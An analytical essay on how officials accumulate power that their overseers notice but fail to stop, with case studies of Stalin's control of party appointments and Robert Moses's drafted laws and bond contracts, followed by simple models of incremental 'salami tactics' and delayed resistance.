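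It is hard to say how much of Hoover's long tenure the files explain. In a 2022 biography, the historian Beverly Gage gives more weight to his popularity and his support in both parties. Hoover also had to give way at times. In 1968, when Johnson personally demanded telephone records connected with the Republican campaign, Hoover first told his deputy to stand firm, but ordered the check the next day. Some of the evidence is gone. According to Time's *FBI*, his secretary, Helen Gandy, testified that she had his personal papers burned or shredded after his death, as he had instructed, and that they contained no official business. *The J. Edgar Hoover Official and Confidential File*, by Theoharis and Schipper, is a guide to one collection that survived.

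### Signs of positional power

Colleagues often know who has influence. Saylor Academy's textbook *Power and Politics* describes a study in which Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer asked 10 of a company's 21 department managers to rank all 21 by influence. The managers did so easily and agreed almost entirely on the top and bottom five. But such rankings measure reputation, so they could underrate someone whose work may go unnoticed, such as the writer of a routine report.

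Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate. A superior who never refuses a request may have stopped checking, or her subordinate may make good proposals, and the count is zero either way. In their model, the superior overrules a fraction E × (1 − α) of proposals, where E is the share she understands and α is the share on which the subordinate wants what she wants. She will refuse 5% if she understands one proposal in ten and the subordinate wants something different half the time, and also if she understands half the proposals and the subordinate wants something different one time in ten. A subordinate who expects a refusal may also not ask, which lowers the count. To tell the two subordinates apart, the organization could have someone else thoroughly investigate a random sample of approved proposals. That person would object to about half of the first subordinate's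 and about one in twenty of the second's.

Another sign is a task that only one person can do, like running the core of San Francisco's network when Terry Childs was in charge of it. The French maintenance workers kept their skills scarce on purpose. But a small firm may have only one person who understands its tax returns because it can't afford two, and an overworked specialist may never have had time to write instructions. A firm can test whether it depends on one person by asking a colleague to do the task from written notes, though if the colleague fails, the cause could be poor notes, deliberate secrecy or a difficult job.

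Dependence may also show in where superiors get their information. If everything the finance manager and the auditors know about payments comes from Marta, she can influence their decisions by leaving something out. But they may rely on her simply because her reports are the most accurate. For a month, the firm could have someone else also compile the report from the original records, then compare the two versions. Differences would need careful interpretation, since a good summary omits things and the newcomer may leave out the wrong ones.

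People also seek the favor of those with real authority. Department heads may take requests to the director's secretary before the director, either because the secretary decides which requests get through or because she knows which form to use. Decisions that regularly suit an adviser's interests are similarly ambiguous. An engineer who always recommends the equipment she was trained on might be protecting her position or might know from experience that it works.

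## Control of appointments: Stalin as General Secretary

Hoover could influence the politicians above him but could not choose them. An official who fills local posts may be able to choose his superiors if his appointees select the delegates who elect them. Historians have long used this mechanism to explain how Joseph Stalin, who became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, defeated his main rivals by 1929. The party's leaders approved most of the early steps, usually to solve an administrative problem.

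### A post for administrative work

Vladimir Lenin and Yakov Sverdlov made most of the Bolshevik (later Communist) Party's decisions between them for more than a year after it seized power in 1917, according to *Resolutions and Decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (Gregor, 1974). In 1919, the party divided this work among three permanent bodies. The Political Bureau (Politburo) dealt with policy, the Organizational Bureau (Orgburo) with organization and staff, and the Secretariat with daily business. All three answered to the Central Committee. The party congress, a large meeting of delegates from local organizations, elected the Central Committee every year. The 1919 rules also made the Central Committee responsible for allocating party personnel, and a department of the Secretariat called Uchraspred did most of this work.

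The party needed such a department because it had grown from 23,600 members in January 1917 to 730,000 in March 1921, and few of its members had ever run an office. Between March and December 1919, the Orgburo met 110 times and the full Central Committee only six times.

The Central Committee made Stalin general secretary on April 3, 1922, with Vyacheslav Molotov and Valerian Kuibyshev as the other two secretaries. He already sat on both the Politburo and the Orgburo. Pravda's notice, *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), consisted mainly of reception hours, with Stalin available to visitors on Tuesdays, Fridays and Saturdays from noon to three. Siegelbaum notes in *Lenin's Succession* that the Secretariat was not particularly prestigious at the time. The French writer Boris Souvarine described a secretary's duties as carrying out the leaders' decisions, handling the mail,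 filing documents and sending out circulars.

Nikolai Krestinsky had held the same combination of offices before Stalin, but that was not enough to make him hard to dismiss. In March 1921, the Tenth Congress removed several supporters of Leon Trotsky, including Krestinsky, from the leading bodies. The list in Archontology's *USSR* shows that all three secretaries lost their posts that month.

The party enlarged the Secretariat's role over the next two years. Most of these decisions appear in Gregor's collection or in the historian Robert Daniels's *Party Congresses and Conferences*:

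| Date | Decision, and who approved it | Need it met | What it added to Stalin's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1922 | The Eleventh Congress approved moving at least 1,000 officials from Moscow to local posts | Outlying areas lacked capable officials | A large batch of postings for his staff to arrange |
| April 1922 | The same congress let the Central Committee authorize provinces to select delegates without an election | Officials cited difficult local conditions | A way to keep opponents out of later congresses |
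| August 1922 | A party conference required a higher party body to confirm each provincial secretary | Local organizations were disorderly and often feuding | Influence over who ran the provinces |
| April 1923 | The Twelfth Congress enlarged the Central Committee from 27 members to 40 | Lenin had asked for a larger committee to prevent a split | New seats for his supporters |
| Late 1923 | The Orgburo approved lists of posts that only the central bodies could fill | The party had poor records of who held which job | Regular control over several thousand senior posts |

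Even in this early period, the party took some steps before they had a formal basis, and the decision on delegates legalized one of them. Samara province was a stronghold of the Workers' Opposition, a group that wanted workers to run the economy through their own elected bodies. The Tenth Congress had condemned the group and banned organized factions. For the Eleventh Congress, Samara's provincial committee picked about 50 delegates itself, with the Central Committee's permission. Gregor thinks an election would have sent members of the opposition.

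Uchraspred made more than 10,000 assignments in the year before the Twelfth Congress of April 1923. At that congress, the former secretary Yevgeny Preobrazhensky complained that the Central Committee had "recommended" about 30% of the provincial party secretaries. Local organizations still formally elected these secretaries, but rejecting a candidate Moscow had recommended was risky.

### The circular flow of power

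Daniels called the resulting mechanism the *circular flow of power*. It has four stages:

1. The Secretariat recommends, confirms or transfers the secretaries who run local party organizations.
2. Those secretaries influence which delegates their organizations send to the congress.
3. The delegates elect the Central Committee.
4. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, the Orgburo and the Secretariat, including the general secretary.

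The general secretary's authority formally comes from the members, but the general secretary also influences the people who choose the delegates. As a result, even if everyone follows the rules, an election at the top no longer tests whether the members want the leaders they have.

Stalin could not immediately use appointments to influence the congresses that elected the Central Committee. The Central Committee that appointed him came from a congress he had not arranged, and a provincial secretary who took up a post in the summer of 1922 could not influence a congress before April 1923. By Preobrazhensky's count, most provincial secretaries at that point had not gained their posts through a recommendation from Moscow. Central control over local organizations also predated Stalin's appointment. *The Secretariat and the Local Organizations in the Russian Communist Party, 1921-1923* (Daniels,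 1957) dates the party's transformation into a monolithic organization to the years immediately after the civil war, so it began under Stalin's predecessors and with Lenin's support.

When a party conference condemned Trotsky's supporters in January 1924, only 3 of its 128 voting delegates belonged to the opposition. At the Thirteenth Congress that May, none of the 748 voting delegates did. Daniels takes this as proof that Stalin had mastered the circular flow.

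These figures are less conclusive than they look. If 30% of the members in every province had supported Trotsky, and the majority in each province had chosen the whole delegation, he would have had no delegates. Indirect elections can leave a minority without delegates even when nobody has appointed the local secretaries. But the secretaries helped decide how their provinces chose delegates, and Moscow had a say in who the secretaries were.

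### Lenin's warning

Lenin had his first stroke in May 1922. In December, the Central Committee made Stalin responsible for enforcing the doctors' restrictions on Lenin's visitors and correspondence. That month, Lenin began dictating the notes for the next party congress that became known as *Lenin's Testament* (1922). He wrote that Stalin, as general secretary, had "unlimited authority concentrated in his hands" and that he was not sure Stalin would always use it with enough caution. On January 4, 1923, Lenin added that Stalin was too rude for the post and that the party should find a way to replace him.

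Lenin noticed the problem within nine months of the appointment, though he had helped create it. At the Eleventh Congress, he had defended Stalin against complaints about his growing power, arguing that effective control required someone with authority.

Lenin also proposed enlarging the Central Committee to 50 or 100 members, so that a quarrel between Stalin and Trotsky would be less likely to split the party. The congresses enlarged it from 27 members to 40 in 1923, 52 in 1924, 63 in 1925 and 71 in 1927. But Stalin influenced who filled the new seats, and many went to regional officials who supported him. He could be outvoted in the small Politburo, where he needed allies of roughly equal standing, so he took disputes to the Central Committee when it suited him. Gregor concludes that Lenin's proposal greatly helped Stalin.

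Some of Stalin's colleagues also tried to restrain him. In the summer of 1923, Grigory Zinoviev, then his ally, moved to limit the general secretary's power. A compromise put several leaders, including Zinoviev and Trotsky, on the Orgburo, where they could watch the appointments. Zinoviev later admitted he had attended only once or twice. Gregor thinks the change would have made no practical difference anyway, because Stalin still ran the Secretariat, which prepared the Orgburo's business.

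The Central Committee heard Lenin's notes in May 1924, four months after his death. Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev were governing with Stalin and wanted him as an ally against Trotsky, whom they saw as the greater danger. The three kept the notes out of the open sessions of the Thirteenth Congress, and Stalin stayed in his post. The bargain resembles those in formal models of how rulers escape their allies' control. Stalin offered to step down more than once in these years, according to History Today's *Stalin and the Communist Party in the 1920s*, but his colleagues did not accept. Lenin's letters first appeared in a Soviet journal in 1956.

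### What the archives changed

In the standard account, Stalin was a patron who placed his own people in thousands of posts and received their votes in return. Harris (2005) questions this account in *Stalin as General Secretary*, arguing that historians have described the general secretary's power over appointments much more often than they have studied it, and that evidence from the Soviet archives strengthens older doubts about whether Stalin could count on the personal loyalty of party officials.

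Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, uses the Secretariat's records to show that it could barely cope with the demand for staff. According to one document, it was assigning people "completely blindly". Harris finds very little evidence that Stalin used the Secretariat to select officials for their loyalty to him. The figure of 10,000 assignments a year also supports Harris, though it is usually cited to show how powerful the department was. It comes to more than 30 every working day, and a small staff with bad records could not have examined the political views of so many people.

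Harris offers another explanation for why provincial secretaries supported the leadership. Their organizations suffered from constant infighting between party committees, local councils and rival officials. In late 1923, Trotsky demanded that members elect all party committees and that the center stop assigning officials. A secretary with many local enemies could expect to lose such an election. The existing system was safer, because Moscow usually settled feuds by moving the people involved to other posts.

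Many officials also agreed with the leadership's policies. The economy had begun to recover under the New Economic Policy, which allowed some private trade, and Trotsky's criticism threatened to reopen debate over that policy. The Politburo majority thought it had reached a compromise with him in early December 1923, but he published his objections in *Pravda* within days. Provincial officials complained that the dispute disrupted their work. According to this explanation, they voted against Trotsky because they wanted stability, and would have done so regardless of who had appointed them.

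Harris's evidence about record-keeping is strong, but it does not rule out political selection. People who choose officials for their loyalty have little reason to record that they did so, and the Secretariat could have treated most postings as routine while choosing carefully for a few dozen important ones. Stalin told the Twelfth Congress that the party should fill its posts with people who could accept the leadership's directives as their own. But he was asking for loyalty to a policy that Zinoviev and Kamenev shared in 1923, and votes against Trotsky in 1924 supported Zinoviev and Kamenev as well as Stalin.

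The split between the three in 1925 is therefore a better test of Stalin's personal following. At the Fourteenth Congress that December, Kamenev openly challenged Stalin's fitness to lead. Zinoviev had long controlled the Leningrad party organization, and its 62 delegates sided with him. Almost all of the other 603 voting delegates supported Stalin. Both results fit the idea that whoever controls a local organization controls its delegates. They also show that Stalin still did not control the Leningrad organization more than three years after becoming general secretary. After the congress, the party leadership replaced its leaders.

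Even this test cannot show whether Stalin's support came from appointments or from alliances. Nikolai Bukharin supported him, and Bukharin's policy of concessions to the peasants was then popular in the party, so a delegate could have voted for that policy without owing the Secretariat anything. When Stalin turned against Bukharin in 1928, the Moscow party secretary, Nikolai Uglanov, took Bukharin's side, although he had supported Stalin three years earlier. Uglanov lost his post that November, which shows that the center could remove an appointee who defied it, even though it could not be sure beforehand what he would do.

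Parts of the appointments explanation remain sound despite Harris's criticism. The Secretariat helped to replace particular opponents, as when Stalin and an ally removed the Georgian party's central committee in 1922 because it resisted their demands. Appointment from above also gave officials a common interest in avoiding contested elections. Harris's account of frightened provincial secretaries is good evidence for this, although he uses it against the standard view. A secretary who depended on the center for his next post had a reason to vote for the people who ran it, even if he was not Stalin's friend.

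The claim that Stalin built a national following by personally choosing loyal officials is much weaker. He also depended on a series of allies, first Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev. Popularity probably mattered little at the start, since ordinary party members hardly knew him. According to *Revolution and Politics in Russia*, he gained great power before he became famous.

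### Where coercion began

No single date separates the permitted steps from the coercive ones. The Bolsheviks had used a political police force against their opponents since the civil war. Inside the party, the 1921 ban on factions made organized disagreement punishable by expulsion. A party congress had approved the ban, but the ban meant that delegates who later voted for the leadership could not safely organize an opposition.

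The clearest change within the party came in 1927. In October, a joint meeting of the Central Committee and the party's disciplinary body, the Central Control Commission, expelled Trotsky and Zinoviev from the Central Committee. Stalin used such joint meetings against each of his rivals in turn, and he enlarged the meetings by inviting supporters from other party bodies. In December, the Fifteenth Congress expelled the opposition's followers from the party. Party bodies made these decisions formally, though the outcome was never in doubt. But the police had already raided an opposition printing operation in September, and in January 1928 they took Trotsky to exile in Central Asia. The government deported him from the country a year later.

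Bukharin and his ally Mikhail Tomsky, the trade-union chief, lost their main posts through party votes in 1929. In 1930, the Sixteenth Congress let both men keep their seats on the Central Committee, along with Alexei Rykov, their other chief ally, who still headed the government. By then, everyone in the leadership knew that Trotsky had been expelled from the party and deported.

Control of appointments never gave Stalin complete security. Daniels reports that nearly 300 of the 1,225 voting delegates at the Seventeenth Congress in 1934 voted against him in the secret ballot for the Central Committee, though other historians dispute the number. Some delegates are also said to have discussed removing him as general secretary, a story that the historian E. A. Rees traces to the émigré writer Boris Nicolaevsky. Within a few years, the police had arrested more than half of the people who attended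 the congress, including many whose careers had depended on the system of appointments.

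## Drafting rules and combining offices: Robert Moses

Unlike Stalin's rivals, officials who wanted to restrain Robert Moses had independent courts, newspapers and free elections to turn to. Yet he led the building of New York's roads, bridges and parks from the 1920s to the 1960s without ever winning an election. He lost his only race, for governor in 1934, in a landslide. His power came mostly from posts whose legal terms he had drafted, and from bridge tolls, which gave him money that no elected official had to vote for.

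The best-known account of Moses's career is *The Power Broker*, a 1974 biography by the journalist Robert Caro. The New Yorker printed parts of it, including *The Power Broker III* (1974), which explains how Moses turned tolls into power. Caro believes Moses deceived the officials who approved his plans. Later writers have questioned how much his success depended on deception.

### The 1924 park law

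In 1924, Moses, a close adviser to New York's governor, Al Smith, drafted the law that created the Long Island State Park Commission and the State Council of Parks. He then headed both for nearly 40 years, according to the National Park Service's *Robert Moses Biography*. The bill had great public support because city residents were buying cars and wanted somewhere to drive, according to Stürmann's *The Construction of Long Island's State Parks and Parkways* (2015). The Legislature passed it and Smith signed it.

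The section on the commission's general powers looked modest. It let the commission acquire parkland with money it already had or received from the Legislature. A later section defined the ways of acquiring land as "gift, agreement, condemnation or entry". The commission combined the word "entry" with an existing conservation law to claim that it could file a notice taking a piece of land, occupy it at once and leave the owner to seek payment from a state court. Legislators could have discovered this by reading the whole bill and looking up the other law. According to Caro, even the bill's sponsor, F. Trubee Davison, studied it properly only after introducing it.

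In December 1924, when the commission had almost used up its $200,000 for buying land, it seized the Taylor estate, 1,500 acres on Long Island that the owner valued at more than $800,000. In its complaint, the owner described state troopers removing it from the property by force. New York's highest court ruled the seizure illegal in *Pauchogue Land Corp. v. Long Island State Park Commission* (1926). Judge Pound reasoned that the commission could take land from an unwilling owner only if it had money to pay for it. Otherwise it "might seize for park purposes all the lands in Suffolk and Nassau counties".

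Moses was therefore not allowed to take this step when he did, but he didn't lose the estate. The Legislature had since provided $1 million, and Pound noted that the commission could lawfully take the land again once it had funds. When the dispute returned to the court as *Pauchogue Land Corp. v. Long Island State Park Commission* (1928), the judges held that the state had taken the land lawfully.

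The Legislature also twice passed bills to limit the commission's power to take land, but Smith vetoed both, according to *Part 4*, an online summary of Caro's biography. With a friendly governor, Moses could keep the power without the legislative majority he had needed to get it.

### City and state posts in one person

When Fiorello La Guardia was elected mayor of New York City in 1933, he asked Moses to run the city's parks. Moses agreed on condition that he could keep his state posts and that the city would merge its five borough park departments under him. As far as observers could remember, nobody had held senior city and state posts at the same time. La Guardia accepted and let Moses draft the necessary bills, which the Legislature passed. Because Moses had openly asked to keep his state posts, La Guardia knew he was bringing a powerful state official into his government.

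Combining offices made Moses politically risky to dismiss. La Guardia could remove him as park commissioner, but Moses was also seeking state money for work the city couldn't afford, such as eliminating railroad crossings in the Rockaways. A mayor who fired him might lose those projects and have to explain the loss to voters.

Moses gained another city post in 1946, when the new mayor, William O'Dwyer, wanted someone to coordinate postwar construction. Moses drafted the local law that created the post. The City Council and the Board of Estimate, which included the mayor, the borough presidents and other elected officials, passed it unanimously after little discussion. One phrase let the coordinator "represent the city in its relations with cooperating state and federal agencies". Moses used this to write himself into contracts as the only city representative those agencies would deal with.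 Anyone on the Board could have read the phrase, but its effect depended on contracts that had not yet been written.

Mayors then relied on Moses to tell them what the federal government wanted, which gave him authority over decisions that were formally theirs. For about twenty years, he told them that federal road officials would never accept a tunnel for the planned Lower Manhattan Expressway. According to Caro, this was untrue, but no mayor checked until Robert Wagner went to Washington in 1965.

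By the late 1950s, Moses held eight posts, according to the New York City Municipal Archives. For the city, he ran the parks department, coordinated construction, chaired the slum clearance committee and sat on the City Planning Commission. He also chaired the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority, the State Council of Parks and the state's Power Authority, and was president of the Long Island commission. Some of these organizations were not clearly separated. The Long Island commission shared its headquarters with two park authorities, and their files are still mixed together, according to the New York State Archives' *Finding Aid Robert Moses Collection*.

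On the Planning Commission, Moses could vote on projects he had proposed in his other posts. Reform groups tried to end this when Wagner took office in 1954. According to Caro's introduction, on Penguin Random House's website, Wagner swore Moses in to two city posts at a ceremony but left out the third, his seat on the commission. The reformers thought they had won, but Moses kept the seat.

### A bridge authority that did not have to end

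Moses owed most of his independence to the Triborough authority. A *public authority* is a body that a government creates to borrow money, build something such as a bridge, and repay the loans from tolls. It borrows by selling *bonds*, which are promises to repay the buyer with interest by a certain date. Before Moses, American legislators generally expected an authority to build one project, repay its bonds, end the tolls, hand the project to the city and close.

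The Legislature created the Triborough Bridge Authority on this pattern in 1933, to complete a bridge linking Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens after the city had run out of money for it. La Guardia appointed Moses to its board in 1934, and Moses became chairman. Under the first section of the law, the authority would last for five years, and after that until it had paid all its bonds. No bond could run for more than 40 years. The authority could owe at most $35 million at a time, a limit the Legislature later raised to $53 million to pay for a second bridge.

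The first bridge opened in 1936 and earned far more than expected. In 1938, it collected $2.9 million in tolls and needed only about $1.8 million for its debt. The original law allowed the authority to use such a surplus only to repay its bonds early, so the more the bridges earned, the sooner Moses would lose control of them.

In 1937, Moses drafted amendments that left the first section's time limit in place. But in section 9, many pages later, he added a sentence that let the authority *refund* its bonds, which means replacing old bonds with new ones. It could issue the new bonds "partly to refund bonds then outstanding and partly for any other corporate purpose". An authority that always had some bonds outstanding would never have to close. Reuben Lazarus, who drafted bills for La Guardia, explained to Caro that an authority could sell 40-year bonds, call them in after 39 years and sell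 new ones for another 40.

The sentence also weakened the debt limit. If the authority had repaid $20 million of its $53 million, it could borrow $20 million again and spend it on something else. The law already let it build roads "connecting" with the approaches to its bridges. Caro points out that a broad reading of "connecting" could cover almost any major road in the city.

The Legislature passed the amendments. Caro believes it would have refused if it had understood them, but the idea behind them was not entirely new. The Port of New York Authority had already tried to persuade its bankers to accept bonds that could pay for unspecified future projects, and in 1935 the bankers agreed to a version that covered one project, the Lincoln Tunnel. A legislator who knew this had a reason to look closely at any clause about refunding. Even so, he would have had to connect two distant sections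 of Moses's bill and ask what would happen to the surplus to see the danger.

### How a surplus paid for new projects

Suppose an authority borrows $40 million at 4% interest to build a bridge, and agrees to repay the loan over 40 years in equal payments of about $2 million a year. The tolls bring in $5 million a year after running costs. Under the old rule, all $5 million goes toward the debt, so the authority repays the loan in about ten years and closes, and the city gets a toll-free bridge.

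Now suppose the authority can keep the surplus and borrow against it. Lenders want some protection against a bad year, so they require the tolls to be at least 1.5 times the yearly payments. The amount of debt the tolls can support is then:

```
(yearly tolls ÷ 1.5) × (1 - 1.04^-40) ÷ 0.04  =  about 13.2 × yearly tolls
```

With tolls of $5 million, this comes to $66 million. The authority owes $40 million, so it can borrow another $26 million without raising tolls or asking for taxes. If it spends some of the new money on bridges that charge tolls, it can borrow again (all amounts are in millions of dollars):

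| Round | Yearly tolls | Debt they support | Already owed | New loan | What the authority builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 66 | 40 | 26 | A second bridge, which earns 3 a year |
| 2 | 8 | 106 | 66 | 40 | A third bridge for 20, which earns 2 a year, and a free parkway for 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 132 | 106 | 26 | Parks and free roads |

The authority has now built $92 million of projects in addition to the first bridge. Its payments are about $6.7 million a year, so it still has $3.3 million a year to spend on engineers and plans. The table leaves out any debt repayment between rounds, which would let the authority borrow even more.

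Caro writes that this process could continue indefinitely, but that would require more and more profitable bridges or steadily rising traffic. In the example, a new bridge adds to the authority's borrowing power only if its yearly tolls exceed about 7.6% of what it cost to build. Free roads and parks use up borrowing power without adding any.

Caro's estimate of how much Moses could raise also seems too high. He calculates that the $4.5 million a year Moses's authorities expected to collect would support $81 million of debt at 4%, $35 million more than they owed. But this leaves lenders a margin of only about 10%, and Caro himself reports that bankers had wanted at least 75% and might later accept 40% or 50%. With a 50% margin, the same income would support about $59 million, leaving $13 million for new projects. At 3% interest and a 40% margin, it would support about $74 million. The mechanism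 worked, but the amount it raised depended heavily on the lenders' terms.

### Powers written into contracts

A legislature can normally take back powers that an earlier one granted. The Triborough law made this difficult by letting the authority write terms into the resolutions under which it sold bonds. These terms could cover tolls, the use of revenue and anything else that affected the bonds' security, and they became part of the contract with the bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so once the authority had sold bonds, the state could not easily reduce the powers covered by these terms without the bondholders' consent. The authority could keep replacing its bonds with new ones, so it could always have bondholders and keep this protection.

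The present law still contains both the power to refund bonds and the terms that bind the state, as the New York State Senate's *Bonds of the authority* (2014) shows. In a related section, which CounselStack's *Agreement of the state* reproduces, New York promises bondholders not to limit the authority's right to run its projects and collect tolls until the authority has paid them in full. It also promises not to allow certain competing bridges and tunnels.

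This protection is strong but not absolute. In 1934, the US Supreme Court let Minnesota delay foreclosures during the Depression, even though the delay altered mortgage contracts. But in 1977, it stopped New Jersey from canceling a promise to the Port Authority's bondholders.

La Guardia discovered the contracts in 1938. He had just assured Governor Herbert Lehman that the city kept ample control over Moses's authorities, and Lehman, relying on that assurance, had signed another of Moses's bills. A month later, the mayor and Moses quarreled over hiring at Triborough, and Moses threatened to bring in the bondholders' lawyers. La Guardia replied that the bondholders had no say in such matters. Moses told him to read the contracts. The mayor's lawyers then confirmed that the authority had the powers Moses claimed.

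Without charges of specific wrongdoing, La Guardia could not remove Moses from Triborough until Moses's term ended three years later, and he dropped the matter. He could have read the contracts before assuring Lehman, but he had thought of authorities as temporary bodies and had trusted Moses's description of them.

### The merger of 1968

Moses gave up his city posts in 1960 to run the World's Fair. In 1962, during a dispute with Governor Nelson Rockefeller, he offered to resign from his state posts. Such threats had worked before, but Rockefeller accepted the resignation. That left Triborough as Moses's main source of power.

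Rockefeller wanted to merge Triborough into a new Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which would also run the subways and commuter railroads and could use bridge tolls to cover their losses. The Legislature approved the plan in 1967. The bondholders had grounds to object, because the state was diverting money that secured their bonds. Chase Manhattan, the bank that acted as their trustee, sued and then settled with the governor, whose brother David was the bank's president. Moses might have continued the fight, but he supported the merger after Rockefeller promised him a role in the new organization. The merger took effect on March 1, 1968, and the role turned out to carry no power.

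Kirkus Reviews criticized Caro for treating the conflict between Rockefeller and Moses as a clash of temperaments, without asking whether the governor's reorganization needed a different kind of administrator. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1975) thought Rockefeller won because he had the backing of his brother David, who represented the bondholders. The reviewer's explanation fits the bond contracts well. They protected the lenders, and they protected Moses only as long as he ran the authority and the lenders were willing to resist changes to it.

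The authority still exists, although under the New York State Senate's *Triborough bridge and tunnel authority* it must close once it has paid all its debts. Rockefeller left its powers largely intact but changed who controlled them, and the 17 members of the MTA's board are now its board too.

### How far Caro's account holds

Caro spent seven years on his research and conducted 522 interviews. Moses replied in a long statement, which Boeing (2021) reproduces in *We Live in a Motorized Civilization*. He insisted that he had built everything with official approval and, in New York City, with the consent of the Board of Estimate. Caro's complaint is that officials often approved without understanding what they were agreeing to, or because they had no alternative. The city lacked the engineers to plan large projects itself, while tolls paid for Moses's engineers, so his plan was often the only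 one ready.

New York's leaders already supported building highways before Moses had built much. In 1929, a group of prominent New Yorkers published a regional plan for 2,548 miles of roads, including a highway across the Bronx, and the press and elected officials praised it. An article in City Journal points out that Moses was not among the dozens of advisers thanked by name in the plan. The article concludes that Moses was a product of this consensus, and that officials fully intended him to spend toll surpluses on new crossings.

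But agreeing to build a highway across the Bronx does not settle whose homes it will replace. In 1953, the Bronx borough president proposed a route for part of the Cross-Bronx Expressway that would take a strip of parkland and a bus terminal instead of the homes of about 1,400 families. Moses refused and threatened to abandon the half-built road. The Board of Estimate delayed, then approved the purchase of the land he wanted. The Board had already approved the sections at either end, so it shared responsibility, but those sections also made it much harder to reject the middle section.

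Federal money is another part of the explanation. The Partisan Review critic argued that Caro paid too little attention to the economic and political system that supplied it. *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, a 2007 essay collection edited by the historians Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, also gives more weight to federal funds, political allies and public support. Other American cities cleared slums and built expressways in the same decades without Moses, so he cannot be the main reason New York did.

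Early surpluses help explain why so much of New York's share of federal money passed through Moses's hands. They paid for plans, which he had ready when federal construction money arrived, as Partisan Review noted. After the war, the growth of federal funding made his control of public works nearly absolute, according to Columbia Magazine.

Public support protected him too. Newspapers and magazines praised Moses for almost four decades, according to *Capitalism's Capital* in the London Review of Books. Caro acknowledges La Guardia saw no way to explain bond contracts to voters who idolized Moses. But Moses did not always get his way. In 1939, the federal War Department refused to let him build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, and the city got a tunnel instead. The Lower Manhattan Expressway was never built either.

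According to Salon (2014), Ballon and Jackson also argue that New York could not have recovered from its decline in the 1970s without the public works of Moses's era. This claim is about what Moses built, so it could be correct even if Caro is right about how he gained the power to build it.

Caro's claim about deception is harder to assess. Anyone can read the refunding clause and the contract terms in the law, but the evidence that legislators misunderstood them in 1937 comes largely from what former officials told Caro decades later. The Legislature also kept enlarging the authority. It merged the city's parkway authority into Triborough in 1940 and its tunnel authority in 1946, as the New York State Senate's *Consolidation* sets out, and let tolls from any project support the merged authority's new bonds. By 1946, the city's lawyers had understood the contracts for eight years, and any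 legislator could have asked them. Legislators may still not have read the terms, or they may have accepted them because they wanted the bridges.

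## Why accumulation that is noticed may not be stopped

The city's lawyers understood Moses's bond contracts by 1938, but the Legislature still gave his authority more to run. Lenin warned his party about Stalin within nine months, and staff at Société Générale asked about Kerviel's trades but accepted his answers. Better monitoring helps when accumulation continues because nobody sees the total. But accumulation can also continue after people have seen the total, because none of them finds it worthwhile to act.

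### Ten small losses

Suppose someone in an organization gains power in ten steps. Each step harms the other members by 4 units, while resisting it would harm them by 10, mostly through quarrels and delays. Members who judge each step separately accept every one, because 4 is less than 10, and lose 40 units in total.

Looking ahead solves the problem if resisting once ends the whole series. At the first step, the members lose 10 by resisting but avoid losing 40. Resisting is still worthwhile at the eighth step, when they would lose 12 over the last three steps. At the ninth, they would lose only 8 over the two remaining steps, so they lose less by giving way.

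But the members may not know whether more steps will follow. Suppose they think the current step is either the last one or part of a series that will run to ten. If they must resist now or never, resisting pays only when:

```
4 + (chance that the rest follow) × 4 × (steps left after this one) > 10
```

| Current step | Loss if all the remaining steps follow | Chance above which resisting pays |
|---|---|---|
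| 1 | 40 | 17% |
| 4 | 28 | 25% |
| 6 | 20 | 38% |
| 8 | 12 | 75% |
| 9 | 8 | Never pays |

With each new step, the members have more evidence that the steps are part of a series, but less left to save. By the time they are sure, resisting may no longer be worthwhile.

They could also let the first step pass and plan to resist the second. They would then lose 4 for certain and another 10 if a second step comes. The expected loss is smaller than if they resisted at once, unless they think a second step is more than 60% likely, so tolerating a first step is often sensible. However, members who put the chance of another step at 50% every time, and always plan to resist the next one, will never resist.

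Divided opponents face a different problem. If five members share the losses equally, each loses 8 over the ten steps, which is less than the 10 that one of them would lose by resisting alone. If they shared the burden of resisting, each would lose only 2, but each would prefer the other four to bear it.

Foresight doesn't help if the members have to resist each step separately. If a refusal blocks only one step and the person asks again the next month, the members lose 10 each time to avoid losing 4. They would lose 100 by blocking all ten steps. With these numbers, resisting is worthwhile only if one refusal prevents at least three steps.

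The political scientist James Fearon reached a related result in a mathematical model of two states that bargain repeatedly over territory. Both states know everything relevant, and the territory a state holds affects its chance of winning a war. One state gradually gives way to the other without a war if small transfers of territory change that chance only slightly, but war may break out if a small transfer can change it sharply. An ambitious state therefore has a reason to avoid any single demand that would sharply increase its chance of winning.

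### Staying below the threshold

This method is often called *salami tactics*. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off ever larger slices of their own party.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a child must have invented salami tactics. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet under the surface. Then the child stands up, which puts no more of the child in the water than before. The child starts wading at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Soon the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

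The parents see every step, but "in the water" has no exact boundary. Schelling thought most commitments are vague in this way, because nobody can define every violation in advance and no country will start a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border. Someone can therefore start with a trespass too small to provoke a response, call it an accident if the other side objects, and treat it as a precedent if they don't.

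Salami tactics sometimes fail because nobody knows exactly how much the other side will tolerate. Schelling believed the Soviet Union misjudged this in Cuba. He suggested that a defender who cannot enforce every detail of a commitment should get a reputation for occasionally overreacting. In the ten-step example, suppose the ambitious member gains 4 from each step and would lose 50 from a harsh response. If the others respond harshly to one step in ten, chosen at random, each step carries an expected penalty of 5 and is no longer worth taking. But the others must be willing to lose 10 over something worth 4, and an organization that punishes requests at random will also discourage useful requests.

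### When allies can no longer rebel

The example held the loss from resisting at 10, but in practice that loss tends to grow as the other person gets stronger. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models how this happens between a dictator and his *ruling coalition*, the allies with whom he shares power. The dictator chooses whether to use his position to take more power from them. The allies see his actions imperfectly and choose whether to attempt a coup, which may fail.

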